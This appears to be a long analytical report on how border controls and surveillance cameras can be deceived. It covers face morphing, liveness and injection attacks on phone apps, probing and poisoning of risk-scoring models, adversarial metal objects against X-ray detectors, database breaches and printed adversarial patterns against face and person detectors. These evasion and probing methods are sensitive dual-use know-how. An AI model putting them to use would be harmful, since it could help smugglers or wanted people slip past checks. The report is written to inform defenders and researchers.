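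Four face recognition models still matched nearly all of the printed morphs to both contributors, because printing blurs fine texture but leaves the shape of the face intact. Paulo and colleagues used only one printer and deliberately did no retraining, so a passport office that trained its detector on scanned photographs should do better than 42%.

In NIST's 2020 tests, most detectors labelled nearly every scanned photograph a morph. That would overwhelm an office with false alarms, but it would not let morphs through. The detector that performed worst in Paulo and colleagues' tests did let morphs through, so an agency has to test its own detector on the kind of photograph it handles.

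Printing seems to affect differential detectors less. BioLab's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0*, from the University of Bologna's testing platform, gives one such detector an equal error rate of 4.83% on printed and scanned images. The test used different faces and morphs from the one that produced the 42% figure, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

Single-image detectors may still catch up. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) presented one that beat nine other recent detectors on four sets of photographs, including in tests on unfamiliar data. The tools that generate morphs are changing too. At the May 2026 workshop, Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology reported that morphs from diffusion models, the technology behind many AI image generators, were the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection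 breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

A passport office can also check for morphs at renewal, using software it may already own, by searching the photographs of all past applicants for matches to the new one. An honest applicant's old pictures should come back with very high scores, while a morph will tend to return either the applicant with a lower score than usual or two different people. Ngan and Grother consider this promising for renewals, though the office would need to calibrate its scores, and first-time applicants have no old pictures to find.

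### How well people do

Godage and colleagues ran the largest test of professionals, recruiting border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and face comparison experts from more than 40 countries. Most were government employees. In one experiment, participants saw a suspect photograph beside a trusted live picture and had to decide whether the suspect photograph was a morph. In the other, they saw only the suspect photograph.

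Accuracy averaged 64.10% among 469 observers with the live picture and 58.98% among 410 observers without it. These figures average the success rates on morphs and on genuine photographs, so guessing would give about 50%. Individual scores with the live picture ranged from 19.75% to 99.50%.

The length of people's training made no significant difference. However, across six lengths of training in face comparison, the single-image results differed with a *p*-value of 0.018, which many researchers would call significant, though Godage and colleagues did not. Even in this comparison, longer training did not bring better results. People with six to twelve months of training averaged 62.53%, while those with more than five years averaged 56.94%, slightly below those with none.

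People may still be able to learn to spot morphs, since the training in question was in comparing faces or examining documents. Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive course on morphs, but practice on them did seem to help. In the experiment with live pictures, average accuracy rose from 57.54% over the first hundred pairs to 69.47% over the last hundred, with participants seeing their score after each hundred. Accuracy also differed by the kind of work people did. Specialists in manual face comparison averaged 72.56% with a live picture, while a comparison group of students averaged 56.91%.

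This may explain why other accounts of training disagree. In *The iMARS Project*, a Dutch interior ministry presentation on an EU research programme, Ong-de Jong (2025) listed as a key finding that training significantly reduces error rates. The programme had built courses specifically on morphs. At the May 2026 workshop, however, the psychologist David Robertson said that untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of morphs as a match, and that explaining the attack to them improved their performance by only 10 percent. The two-thirds figure appears to come from an experiment he published in 2017, for which Godage and colleagues cite 68%. A short warning probably helps less than hours of examples with feedback. Robertson would prefer agencies to select officers who are naturally good at recognising unfamiliar faces.

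Some software did better than the average professional in the same tests. One differential detector scored about 98% on digital images, while another labelled every picture a morph and so scored exactly 50%.

Performance at a real border could well be worse than in these experiments. The participants knew they were looking for morphs, and two-thirds of the single images were morphs. A border officer may see very few in a whole career.

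### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

The rarity of morphs is a problem for software too. Suppose an airport runs a detector on 20,000 travellers a day, one traveller in 100,000 carries a morph, and the detector catches 80% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest travellers. These numbers are invented, but the detection rate is slightly better than the 72% that Ngan described, with the same 1% false alarm rate.

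On average 0.2 morphs a day pass through the airport, and the detector catches 0.16 of them, or about one every six days. It also flags about 200 honest travellers every day. That makes 200 ÷ 0.16 = 1,250 false alarms for every morph it catches. In general, if a fraction *m* of travellers carry morphs, the detector catches a fraction *d* of those and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else, the number of false alarms per catch is

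(1 − *m*)·*f* / (*m·d*)

If each alarm takes an officer ten minutes to resolve, the airport needs about 33 hours of staff time a day. It also seems hard for officers to stay alert when they check more than a thousand innocent people for every real case.

The answer depends heavily on how common morphs are.

| Travellers carrying a morph | Morphs caught per day | False alarms per day | False alarms per morph caught |
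|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16 | 200 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 200 | 125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 200 | 12.5 |

An airport can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but it will then miss more morphs. NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, ranks detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would cut the 200 daily alarms to 60. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency set the threshold so that its staff can handle the daily number of alarms, and perhaps skip the test for passports from countries that photograph applicants themselves. They also mention loosening the face matcher a little to offset the detector's extra rejections. The airport would then catch more morphs but admit more ordinary impostors.

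A second check helps more. Ngan and Grother advise officers to take a fresh, high-quality photograph of a flagged traveller. If bad lighting at the gate caused the poor score, the new photograph should match the passport much better. If it still matches badly and the passport is fairly new, a morph becomes more likely. Some passports also hold fingerprints, which officials often collect in person, so an officer can check whether the traveller's fingers match. If the second check cleared 99 of every 100 honest travellers and no morphs, the 1,250 honest travellers flagged would fall to 12.5. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A traveller who has aged a lot could fail both face comparisons, so fingerprints are the more useful second check.

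In 2026, Ngan proposed running the best detectors "behind the scenes" at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Nobody would miss a flight because of a flag, and the agency would learn how common morphs are.

### Known cases

Nobody currently knows how common morphed photos are. Ngan and Grother write that their prevalence is hard to measure without technical means of detection, and that the cases found so far were discovered through traditional border and immigration work. Christoph Busch, a Norwegian-based researcher who has followed the subject for years, said in 2025 that the question was impossible to answer.

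The best-known case was a political stunt, recounted in *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2022). In September 2018, German activists from the group Peng! applied for a passport with a morph of one member and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and received an authentic German passport. The case shows that a morph could get through a passport office in a country with careful procedures. It is not evidence about border gates, because the activists wanted publicity and weren't trying to get a second person across a border.

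The Slovenian cases are closer to what Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni had feared. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) says that Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in twelve months. The clients were Albanian citizens applying for Slovenian passports, and the sellers offered a professional service with a route through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Matjaž Torkar presented the cases again at a NIST conference in 2022. The cases are good evidence that people have paid for this attack and that it can be concentrated on one route. An average rate such as one in 100,000 would then be far too low for some flights and too high for most others, so using a detector on suspect routes would do more good than using it evenly across an airport.

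Larger totals exist, but they are harder to interpret. Science Norway, a research news site, reported that border inspectors around Europe had discovered over 1,000 passports with morphed photographs. In a survey at NIST's 2025 conference, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50. By their answers, those sixteen people saw over 2,300 incidents that year. But people who attend a session on face recognition are more likely than most to have seen morphing, and some may have counted the same incidents.

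In April 2025, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs presented *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, which described applications for electronic travel permits that people submit from their own phones. In some of the more sophisticated cases, someone appeared to have blended different travellers' faces into a portrait of the same man. Prince could not confirm this because the department had no original photographs to compare. In most cases where applicants broke the rule requiring a live photograph, the department suspected travel or immigration agents making money from the applications. The blending may partly have been a way to get poor pictures past the app's quality checks. If so, the pictures were morphs, but no two people were sharing a document.

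All these counts leave out morphs that nobody noticed. They probably also over-represent clumsy morphs and those whose users aroused suspicion for another reason, such as a strange itinerary.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

To submit a morph, the applicant or someone helping them must control the picture at some point. They have no chance to do so if an official takes the photograph and sends it straight to the passport system. Ngan and Grother call this one of the most effective defences. It also avoids the base-rate problem, because nobody has to pick out one bad photograph among 100,000.

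The burden falls mainly on applicants, some of whom would have to travel a long way. Ngan and Grother suggest certified photographers in town halls or post offices, who would send pictures directly and securely to the issuing agency. They trust unattended photo booths less, because an applicant could hold a morphed photo up to the camera unless the booth can detect this. Ong-de Jong recommended that Europe phase out printed photographs, photograph applicants digitally under supervision and wait before allowing enrolment by phone.

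On the evidence here, Germany has gone furthest to keep morphed photographs out of passports. In 2020 its government adopted a law requiring passport photographs to be taken at the passport office or sent digitally by a photographer, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. By October 2025 the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei had installed its photo terminals at around 5,500 locations. The change was still incomplete in August 2025, when roughly half of the photographs came from equipment on site and the rest from digital cameras, scans or cloud services. Some offices had trouble placing the terminals because staff had to be able to see them at all times, which ruled out many of the lobbies and waiting rooms that had space.

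It is harder to tell which other countries have such a rule. One supplier of supervised photo kiosks reported customers and projects in Sweden, Switzerland, Lithuania and Estonia, but that does not show that the law there requires people to use the kiosks. Another supplier hoped that other countries would follow Germany's lead, which suggests that many had not. Di Domenico and colleagues wrote in 2026 that passport procedures in many countries often lack supervised live capture.

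A country's rule protects only the passports it issues, but its border gates must also accept foreign ones, including those from countries where applicants still bring their own photos. Supervising the photo also doesn't stop a corrupt photographer or official, or a traveller who borrows a lookalike's passport. Even if every country changed its rules tomorrow, a ten-year passport issued today with a morphed photo would remain valid until 2036.

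## How else can border control be deceived or broken into?

A face morph puts a false photograph into a genuine passport. Travellers who can't obtain such a passport can try to deceive other checks: the app for applying from home, the screening used to decide whom officers question, the gate and the baggage scanner. Other attackers may directly target the databases behind these checks. For most of these attacks, the evidence comes from tests or from reasoning about how the systems work. The best-documented break-in, at an American contractor in 2019, did not involve fooling a model.

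### Applying from a phone

Some countries, including Australia, let people apply for travel permits from their own phones. The app may photograph an identity document, film the applicant and compare the two faces. It has to check whether the document is genuine, whether the camera is filming a live person and whether the document belongs to that person.

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a face on a screen or a mask. The usual defence is liveness detection. Active systems require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyse the picture for signs such as the texture of paper or the glow of a screen.

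An injection attack bypasses the camera by feeding false images into the data stream, and the app treats them as if the phone had just filmed them. Software that looks for traces of paper or screens can miss injected video, which need not contain any. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sought protection against such attacks and required it to differ from existing liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

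DHS has tested commercial products in a series called the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* describes the purpose as preventing fraud when people apply for government services, open bank accounts or verify social media accounts. The tests therefore don't reproduce a border application, though many of the steps are the same.

Document checks did worst. DHS tested seven systems on genuine documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from a laboratory run by its investigators. Five systems accepted too many of the fraudulent documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One of them rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of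 fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to accept a fraudulent document than a genuine one.

A forged document can carry the applicant's own photograph. The applicant is then a live person whose face matches the document, so they need neither a mask nor a deepfake, and better face recognition would not stop them. If a document check accepts 13.8% of forgeries, and the liveness and face checks each pass 99% of honest users, about 13.5% of these applicants will get through all three.

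A picture of a card is poor evidence. *Inside DHS’s RIVR* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS tests the software on smartphone images. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing country has digitally signed, and an app that reads the chip can rely less on the picture. A travel app that requires a chip should therefore do better than these results suggest.

Liveness detection did better, but results varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems kept successful attacks within DHS's limit, but only one of twelve passive systems did. That passive system, from Paravision, let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

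Even a 1.7% success rate could be too high for an app that allows unlimited retries. Forty independent attempts would give an attacker about a 50% chance of success, while three would give only 5%. Real attempts may not be independent, because a mask that failed once will probably fail again, but limiting retries still seems an easy and useful defence.

An impostor can also use a similar person's genuine document. DHS tested 16 face matchers with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all of DHS's minimum standards. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and that only seven systems kept that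 rate acceptable. Tests that pair random strangers therefore understate the risk from an impostor who chooses a document carefully.

Shufti, one of the better suppliers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a gang with 1,000 stolen documents from people demographically similar to its client would have about an 18% chance of holding at least one that falsely matches the client, assuming the comparisons are independent.

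In September 2026 DHS extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, DHS was still opening applications in stages for document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. The earlier error rates may be too optimistic for these newer methods.

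A witness quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing wrap up digital identity verification helps stop fraud before it starts* described criminals defeating liveness checks at digital banks and tax preparers with "nothing more exotic than face swapping software available to anyone". A border app that relied on the same kind of check would probably have the same weakness.

A successful presentation attack is a failure of the liveness model. An injection attack may also deceive that model, but the more basic mistake is trusting images from a device the applicant controls.

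### Probing the screening system

Border agencies can also rate the risk posed by passengers, visa applicants and cargo before they arrive, using booking details, application forms, customs declarations and past travel. An attacker can probe this screening by sending harmless cases through it and noting which ones officers stop. A traveller with valid papers and nothing illegal in their luggage risks little if searched, so probing is much safer than trying to deceive a gate.

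Suppose officers search half of a smuggling ring's couriers on 60% of their trips and the other half on 5%, because of differences in their travel details. The ring doesn't know which couriers are which. If it picks one at random, the chance of a search is 32.5%. If it first sends everyone on three trips without contraband and then picks a courier whom officers didn't search on any of them, the chance falls to about 9%.

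More clean trips would bring the figure closer to 5%, but not below it. If officers choose that 5% at random, the ring can't learn to avoid being chosen. This is a good reason to search some people with low risk scores, even though most of those searches will find nothing.

A smuggler can probe cargo screening in the same way by sending legal goods. Probing is harder for visa applicants, because they usually pay a fee for each attempt and a refusal can count against them later. But an agent who files applications for hundreds of clients can compare the results without anyone applying twice. The agents whom Australian officials suspected of breaking the live-photograph rule may have been able to do this.

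If a model learns from past searches, someone can also influence it through the records of those searches. A bribed customs officer could record a smuggler's containers as clean, and the next version of the model might then rate similar containers as safe. This is poisoning, but a front company could have much the same effect without false records by shipping only legal goods for a year. If officers had found contraband in 2 of 100 containers from one exporter, another 100 inspections that found nothing would halve the rate to 1%.

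These attacks are plausible given how scoring systems work, but plausibility is weaker evidence than a documented case. Probing also works against a fixed checklist, perhaps better, because the checklist produces the same result every time. Machine learning adds the risk that corrupted records will change decisions about other people. If the agency also uses a language model to process supporting letters, applicants control even more of the input.

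### Going where the gate isn't working

Presentation attacks are harder at a staffed gate than at home. An officer may notice a mask, and a traveller who holds a photograph up to the camera will look suspicious. An attacker would need access to the gate's equipment to inject false video. Finding a crossing where nobody is doing the biometric check may be easier.

In September 2026 the EU's Entry/Exit System still had such gaps. Its formal 150-day grace period expired on 6 September (Corry, 2026, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*), but Liang reported that the informal delay for nine countries had no end date. On 7 September, Rowland (2026) wrote in *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today* that the port of Dover had not begun the biometric checks required for ferries.

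*EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in August that authorities were switching the system off when the number of users overwhelmed it, so they collected no biometrics from passengers who crossed while it was off. Airlines warned of missed connections and congested terminals, and Euronews' *EU under industry pressure over ‘shambolic’ EES rollout* (2026) described a wider travel industry campaign to relax the checks further.

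The gap matters because the system can't link two identities to one person if it never collected their face image or fingerprints. Someone with passports in two names might enter on one and leave on the other, or return under the second name after a ban. This would not always work, because officers can still inspect passports when the system is off. Someone avoiding the biometric check could travel on a busy day, and a group that wanted to disable it could try to lengthen the queue. Ordinary crowding was enough to cause the reported shutdowns. The weakness was not in the face matcher, which was not in use.

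The United States has similar gaps at its land borders. *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* (McConvey, 2026) named vehicle screening and incomplete exit systems among the remaining obstacles in October.

### Hiding a knife from the baggage scanner

Baggage screening provides a clearer example of an attack on the model itself. An X-ray detector draws a box around each suspected item and labels it to help a human inspector. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to make such detectors fail by placing small metal objects near a knife or a pair of scissors, without covering it.

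The printed patterns that can fool an ordinary camera are useless here, because an X-ray image mostly shows how much of the beam gets through. For a beam of initial intensity *I*₀, the intensity behind an object of thickness *x* is

*I* = *I*₀·e^(−*μx*)

where *μ* depends on the material. Ink barely affects the beam, but a piece of iron leaves a dark shape. Liu and colleagues therefore had software adjust the objects' shapes on a simulated scanner until a detector they had full access to made more mistakes. A second program searched for the most damaging positions in the bag.

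They printed 16 objects in iron, packed them with ordinary belongings and scanned them on a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports, producing 80 test images. The table gives two detectors' mean average precision, which combines how many prohibited items a detector finds with how often its labels are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Position of the metal objects | DOAM detector | Faster R-CNN detector |
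|---|---|---|
| No objects | 91 | 95 |
| Best position found | 33 | 25 |
| Best position, slightly shifted or rotated | 51 | 57 |
| Random position in the suitcase | 76 | 76 |

In most of the experiments, apparently including this one, Liu and colleagues aimed only to make the detector give the wrong label, so a fall from 91 to 33 does not mean that it missed 58% more knives. A detector that called a folding knife a pair of scissors would lose points, but an inspector would still have a reason to open the bag. The effect also varied by item. With the objects in the best position, DOAM's score for utility knives fell from 83 to 3, while its score for scissors fell only from 84 to 66.

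The scanner was realistic, but the manufacturer treats its detection software as a trade secret, so Liu and colleagues trained and tested their own detectors. Their attack also worked on detectors they had not used to design the objects, which makes it more worrying. But a smuggler would also have to fool the person looking at the screen and keep the objects in place while the bag moved. The results for shifted and random positions are probably a better guide to what would happen at a checkpoint, where an attacker gets little chance to practise. Liu and colleagues assume that inspectors would not let someone test the system repeatedly.

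The work dates from 2023, and newer detectors may respond differently. A similar attack on cargo scanners is plausible because they also use X-rays, but a container is much larger and more crowded than the bags in this experiment. An attacker may not need to fool a neural network. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Mowery and others, who attacked a full-body X-ray scanner by other means.

### Stealing the pictures

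The theft from Perceptics, a subcontractor to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), is a demonstrated case. In 2018 CBP began testing face recognition on people in moving vehicles at Anzalduas, Texas, using image-capture equipment from Perceptics. *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that on at least three occasions between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics staff got permission to maintain the equipment and used the visit to copy travellers' pictures.

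Perceptics staff carried the pictures on an unencrypted USB drive to the company's office in Tennessee and put them on its server, without CBP's authorisation or knowledge. Some time before 13 May 2019, a hacker broke into the company's network with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The hacker demanded 20 bitcoin and threatened to publish stolen data. Perceptics didn't pay, and the hacker uploaded more than 9,000 files to the dark web, a part of the internet reached through anonymising software.

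The network held about 184,000 image files of travellers' faces, or roughly 100,000 pictures after CBP removed duplicates. CBP found 19 of them on the dark web. The network also held 105,000 images of number plates from earlier projects, which Perceptics had obtained with permission but kept longer than the one year allowed. CNN (2020) reported that its own analysis found at least 50,000 American plate numbers on the dark web.

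CBP judged the harm to individuals to be low, partly because nothing linked the stolen pictures to names or other personal details. It may have underestimated the harm, since face recognition can sometimes match a face to a name. The inspector general warned that people could use such pictures to find out more about travellers as the technology improved.

The attack combined misuse of authorised access with an ordinary intrusion. Nobody fooled the face matcher, and CBP wasn't using the pictures to verify identities or create border records. But machine learning was still involved, because an investigation by Unisys, the main contractor, found that Perceptics had copied the images "to improve performance". Companies that develop recognition software want large collections of realistic pictures, which gives their staff a reason to move sensitive data to places where the government can't protect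 it. Disabling the USB ports, as CBP did afterwards, would have protected the images much better than a more accurate model.

### Changing or reading the watchlist

Deleting the alert for a wanted man may get him through border control even if the face matcher works perfectly, whereas stealing copies of photographs from a border database does not change the next decision.

In Europe, officers look for such alerts in the Schengen Information System (SIS). It holds about 93 million records, mostly of objects such as stolen vehicles, and about 1.7 million are linked to people, according to Engadget's *The EU's border security software is reportedly full of holes*. Many of those people don't know they are in the system, so a leak could help wanted people avoid the police even if the attacker changed no records.

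The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, inspected the system in December 2023. Its public summary, *Audit Report on Large-Scale IT System Concerned* (2025), does not list the flaws it found, but the EDPS told eu-LISA, which runs the system, to carry out every recommendation and report on progress every three months. Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025), drawing on what appears to be the same audit, reported that the system had thousands of security problems that the auditor rated as high severity and an "excessive number" of accounts with administrator access.

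Sopra Steria, the company that maintains the system, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems after eu-LISA reported them, according to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*. Information Security Buzz reported that the company wanted an extra €19,000 for one fix, while eu-LISA argued that its monthly payments of at least €519,000 already covered such work. It also reported that 69 people whom the EU did not directly employ had access without proper clearance. Sopra Steria said its role followed the legal and contractual rules for the system.

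These are serious weaknesses, but they are not evidence of an attack. In July 2025 the European Commission said it had no evidence that anyone had obtained or stolen SIS data (Agence Europe, *Security flaws in Schengen Information System*, 2025). That is only moderately reassuring, because a skilled intruder might leave no evidence, particularly in a system with too many administrators. Some of the flaws may since have been fixed. eu-LISA's *2025 year in review* gives a 98% implementation rate for audit recommendations, but that figure covers audits in general and does not show which SIS problems remain.

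The reported weaknesses involved software flaws and excessive access, and would have been just as serious if officers had compared every face by eye. Connections to newer systems could make them more dangerous. Engadget relayed a warning that linking SIS to the Entry/Exit System, which is connected to the internet, would make SIS much easier to hack. The warning is plausible but hard to assess from outside, because the added risk depends on how well eu-LISA separates the two systems. In 2025 eu-LISA began using a shared biometric matching service for the Entry/Exit System and the EU's visa database. An intruder who could tamper with that service might affect both visa checks and border crossings without breaking into each system separately.

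## Can people avoid or mislead automated cameras?

Border gates photograph travellers who stop and face the lens, but street cameras have to work with people who are walking, eating or looking at their phones. Some of those people don't want a machine to recognise them. They can cover their faces, keep out of view or wear an adversarial pattern, which is computed to make a vision model err. Such patterns have caused errors in many models in experiments, but few researchers have tried them on the kind of system that police use.

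### From camera to officer

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), an official glossary for England and Wales, describes the steps in live facial recognition, from the video image to an officer's decision. An attacker can target any of these steps.

| Step | What should happen | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software finds a face, or a whole person, in the video | The later steps never start |
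| Feature extraction | A model turns the face into a template, the list of numbers that represents it | The template resembles the wrong person's, or nobody's |
| Comparison | Software scores the template against everyone on the watchlist | A low score hides a wanted person, while a high one can implicate somebody else |
| Alert | An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach | The officer dismisses a correct alert, or is too busy with false ones to act on it |

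Recognition also works only in part of the camera's view, the "zone of recognition", where focus, resolution and light are good enough. Someone can be clearly visible in the footage but too far away to match.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) includes four London deployments on 6 and 8 January. Together they scanned an estimated 61,000 faces against a watchlist of about 16,800, which is roughly a billion comparisons. At a threshold of 0.64, the system produced 33 alerts, and the police recorded none of them as false. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 comparisons would have produced about 10,000 false alerts.

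These records can't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert. To estimate that, police can put officers and staff on a test watchlist and send them through the crowd. The testers presumably show their faces, so the result says little about how well disguises work.

### How a computed pattern works

A model that labels images in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer. The attacker wants a change that moves an image across a boundary into another region. In the standard statement of the problem, the attacker tries to

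maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original image, *δ* is the change made to it, *f* is the model and *y* is the correct answer. *L* measures how wrong the model is, and *ε* limits the size of the change. An attacker who wants to impersonate a particular person instead minimises the error measured against that person's name.

The attacker reverses the training process, holding the model fixed and adjusting the image to increase the error. Software calculates which direction of change increases the error, makes a small change in that direction and repeats.

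Tiny changes to an image can be enough to mislead a model because their effects add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the colour values in an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and an attacker moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but they contain many such sums, so small changes can add up in much the same way.

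Someone on a street can't adjust every pixel of the camera's image, so physical attacks usually confine the pattern to an object, such as glasses or a shirt, but allow large colour changes there. The attacker also computes the pattern using many pictures, so that it doesn't depend on one exact pose.

### The first printed attacks

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They printed patterns on paper, for about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them to the front of ordinary glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test two face recognition models. One model was trained to recognize the three of them and seven other people, and the other was trained to recognize them and 140 celebrities.

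Each researcher tried to evade both models. In five of these six tests, the model misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of pictures. In the sixth, the normal-sized frames never worked, probably because the wearer was the only person with glasses in that model's training data. With larger frames, the model misidentified the wearer in 80% of pictures.

Impersonating a randomly chosen person was harder. Four of six attempts worked in at least 87% of pictures, and the other two worked in about 16%. When the models could name someone only above a set confidence level, those two failed completely, while two of the others still succeeded every time.

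Sharif and colleagues had full knowledge of both models and took the pictures at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. They acknowledged that a street camera would be harder to fool, because the wearer might be unable to control the distance or the light.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detection step. They computed a pattern for a board about 40 centimetres square, which a person would hold in front of their body to hide from YOLOv2, a popular program for detecting objects and people. When they digitally pasted the pattern onto photographs of pedestrians, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87%, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

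The evidence for the printed version is weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and reported that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. It had to be in the right position, and their patterns did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different design. They also tested software that detects people, not software that recognises them, so a board held at chest height could hide someone from a system that counts intruders while leaving their face visible to a face-matching system.

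### What printing, distance and a new model do to a pattern

The subtlest patterns are lost in printing. When Sharif and colleagues let software alter a whole face digitally, it needed to change the average pixel by only 1.7 units of colour value. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would hide such a small change, so they used glasses with bold colours instead.

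Even bold patterns work less well when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) computed patterns to hide objects such as cups and stop signs from two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a pattern and 0.66 with a digital one. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers printed the same patterns with a professional printer costing about $35,000. Some of the loss in effectiveness came from inaccurate colours and some from the camera, whose pixel values changed even when nothing in the scene moved.

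A camera captures less detail at a distance. A face that is 150 pixels wide at 3 metres is only about 15 pixels wide at 30 metres, and a pattern on a pair of glasses shrinks to a few coloured dots. An early sceptical paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), found that changing the camera's distance severely disrupted most attacks. Attacks also depend on angle, since a pattern on the chest does nothing for someone walking away from the camera, and on light, which changes the pattern's colours.

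A pattern computed for one model may also fail on another. Attackers can get around this if they can query the system and adjust the pattern based on its responses. Sharif and colleagues digitally added glasses to photos to fool Face++, a commercial service whose workings they didn't know. This took an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair of people. A passer-by gets no score back from a police camera, so attackers usually compute the pattern on publicly available models and hope it also works on the one the police use. If the police then change their algorithm, they have to make new templates from the original pictures, and the attacker may need a new pattern without knowing it.

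In the largest test of whether attacks transfer to commercial products, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tried published attacks on the sign readers in four popular car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, and worked every time in the other two. The original papers had reported an average success rate of about 52%. Although sign readers differ from surveillance cameras, the result is a good reason to give less weight to success rates from open models, but not to assume that commercial products are safe.

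### Newer tests

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent experiment closest to a deployed face recognition system, a test of a commercial camera without access to its software. Five volunteers whose faces were already registered with the camera each held a phone near their mouth, displaying a pattern computed for them using three other face recognition models. The most effective version made the camera report the wrong identity in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier kinds of pattern. Leonenkova and colleagues report that a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face was not enough.

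The test was small, with five volunteers standing close to one camera. It is still stronger evidence than a higher success rate on an open model would be, because the attackers knew no more about the camera than an ordinary buyer would. On a street, the wearer would have to keep the screen pointed at a camera much farther away and probably overhead.

The shape of an accessory may matter as well as its colour. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that flat printed accessories work less well on commercial systems and that anti-spoofing software can detect them. Three-dimensional accessories have evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

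Research on whole-person detection has moved to conditions closer to street surveillance. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern on clothing and filmed the wearer with cameras mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The detector was YOLOv5, for which they had computed the pattern.

| What the person was doing | Detected in ordinary clothes | Detected in patterned clothes |
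|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 9% |
| Sneaking | 100% | 8% |
| Running | 100% | 16% |
| Swinging their arms | 100% | 29% |
| Walking | 100% | 36% |

Walking gave one of the worst results for the wearer because moving limbs cover and distort the pattern. Some older detectors also recognised the wearer almost every time from certain angles behind. But distance helped the wearer, because a detector has less detail to work with when a person is far away, and a pattern that covers a shirt stays visible at greater distances than one on a pair of glasses.

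However, a camera takes many frames as someone walks past. The chances of detection in each frame are not independent, since a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. But a detection rate of 36% while walking still seems far too high for someone who must avoid even one good picture.

The effect of one missed frame depends on the tracking software. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that a tracker can recover a person's identity over time, so an attack that works in one frame may achieve little. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, a tracker that relies on repeated detections lost the person wearing the pattern for as many as 74 frames in a row, compared with 10 for someone in ordinary clothes. Another tracker, which searches each new frame for the person it is already following, lost the wearer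 for only 8 frames, compared with 6. Wang and colleagues suspect that memory also protected the cars, because their software kept each recognised sign in memory until the car had passed it.

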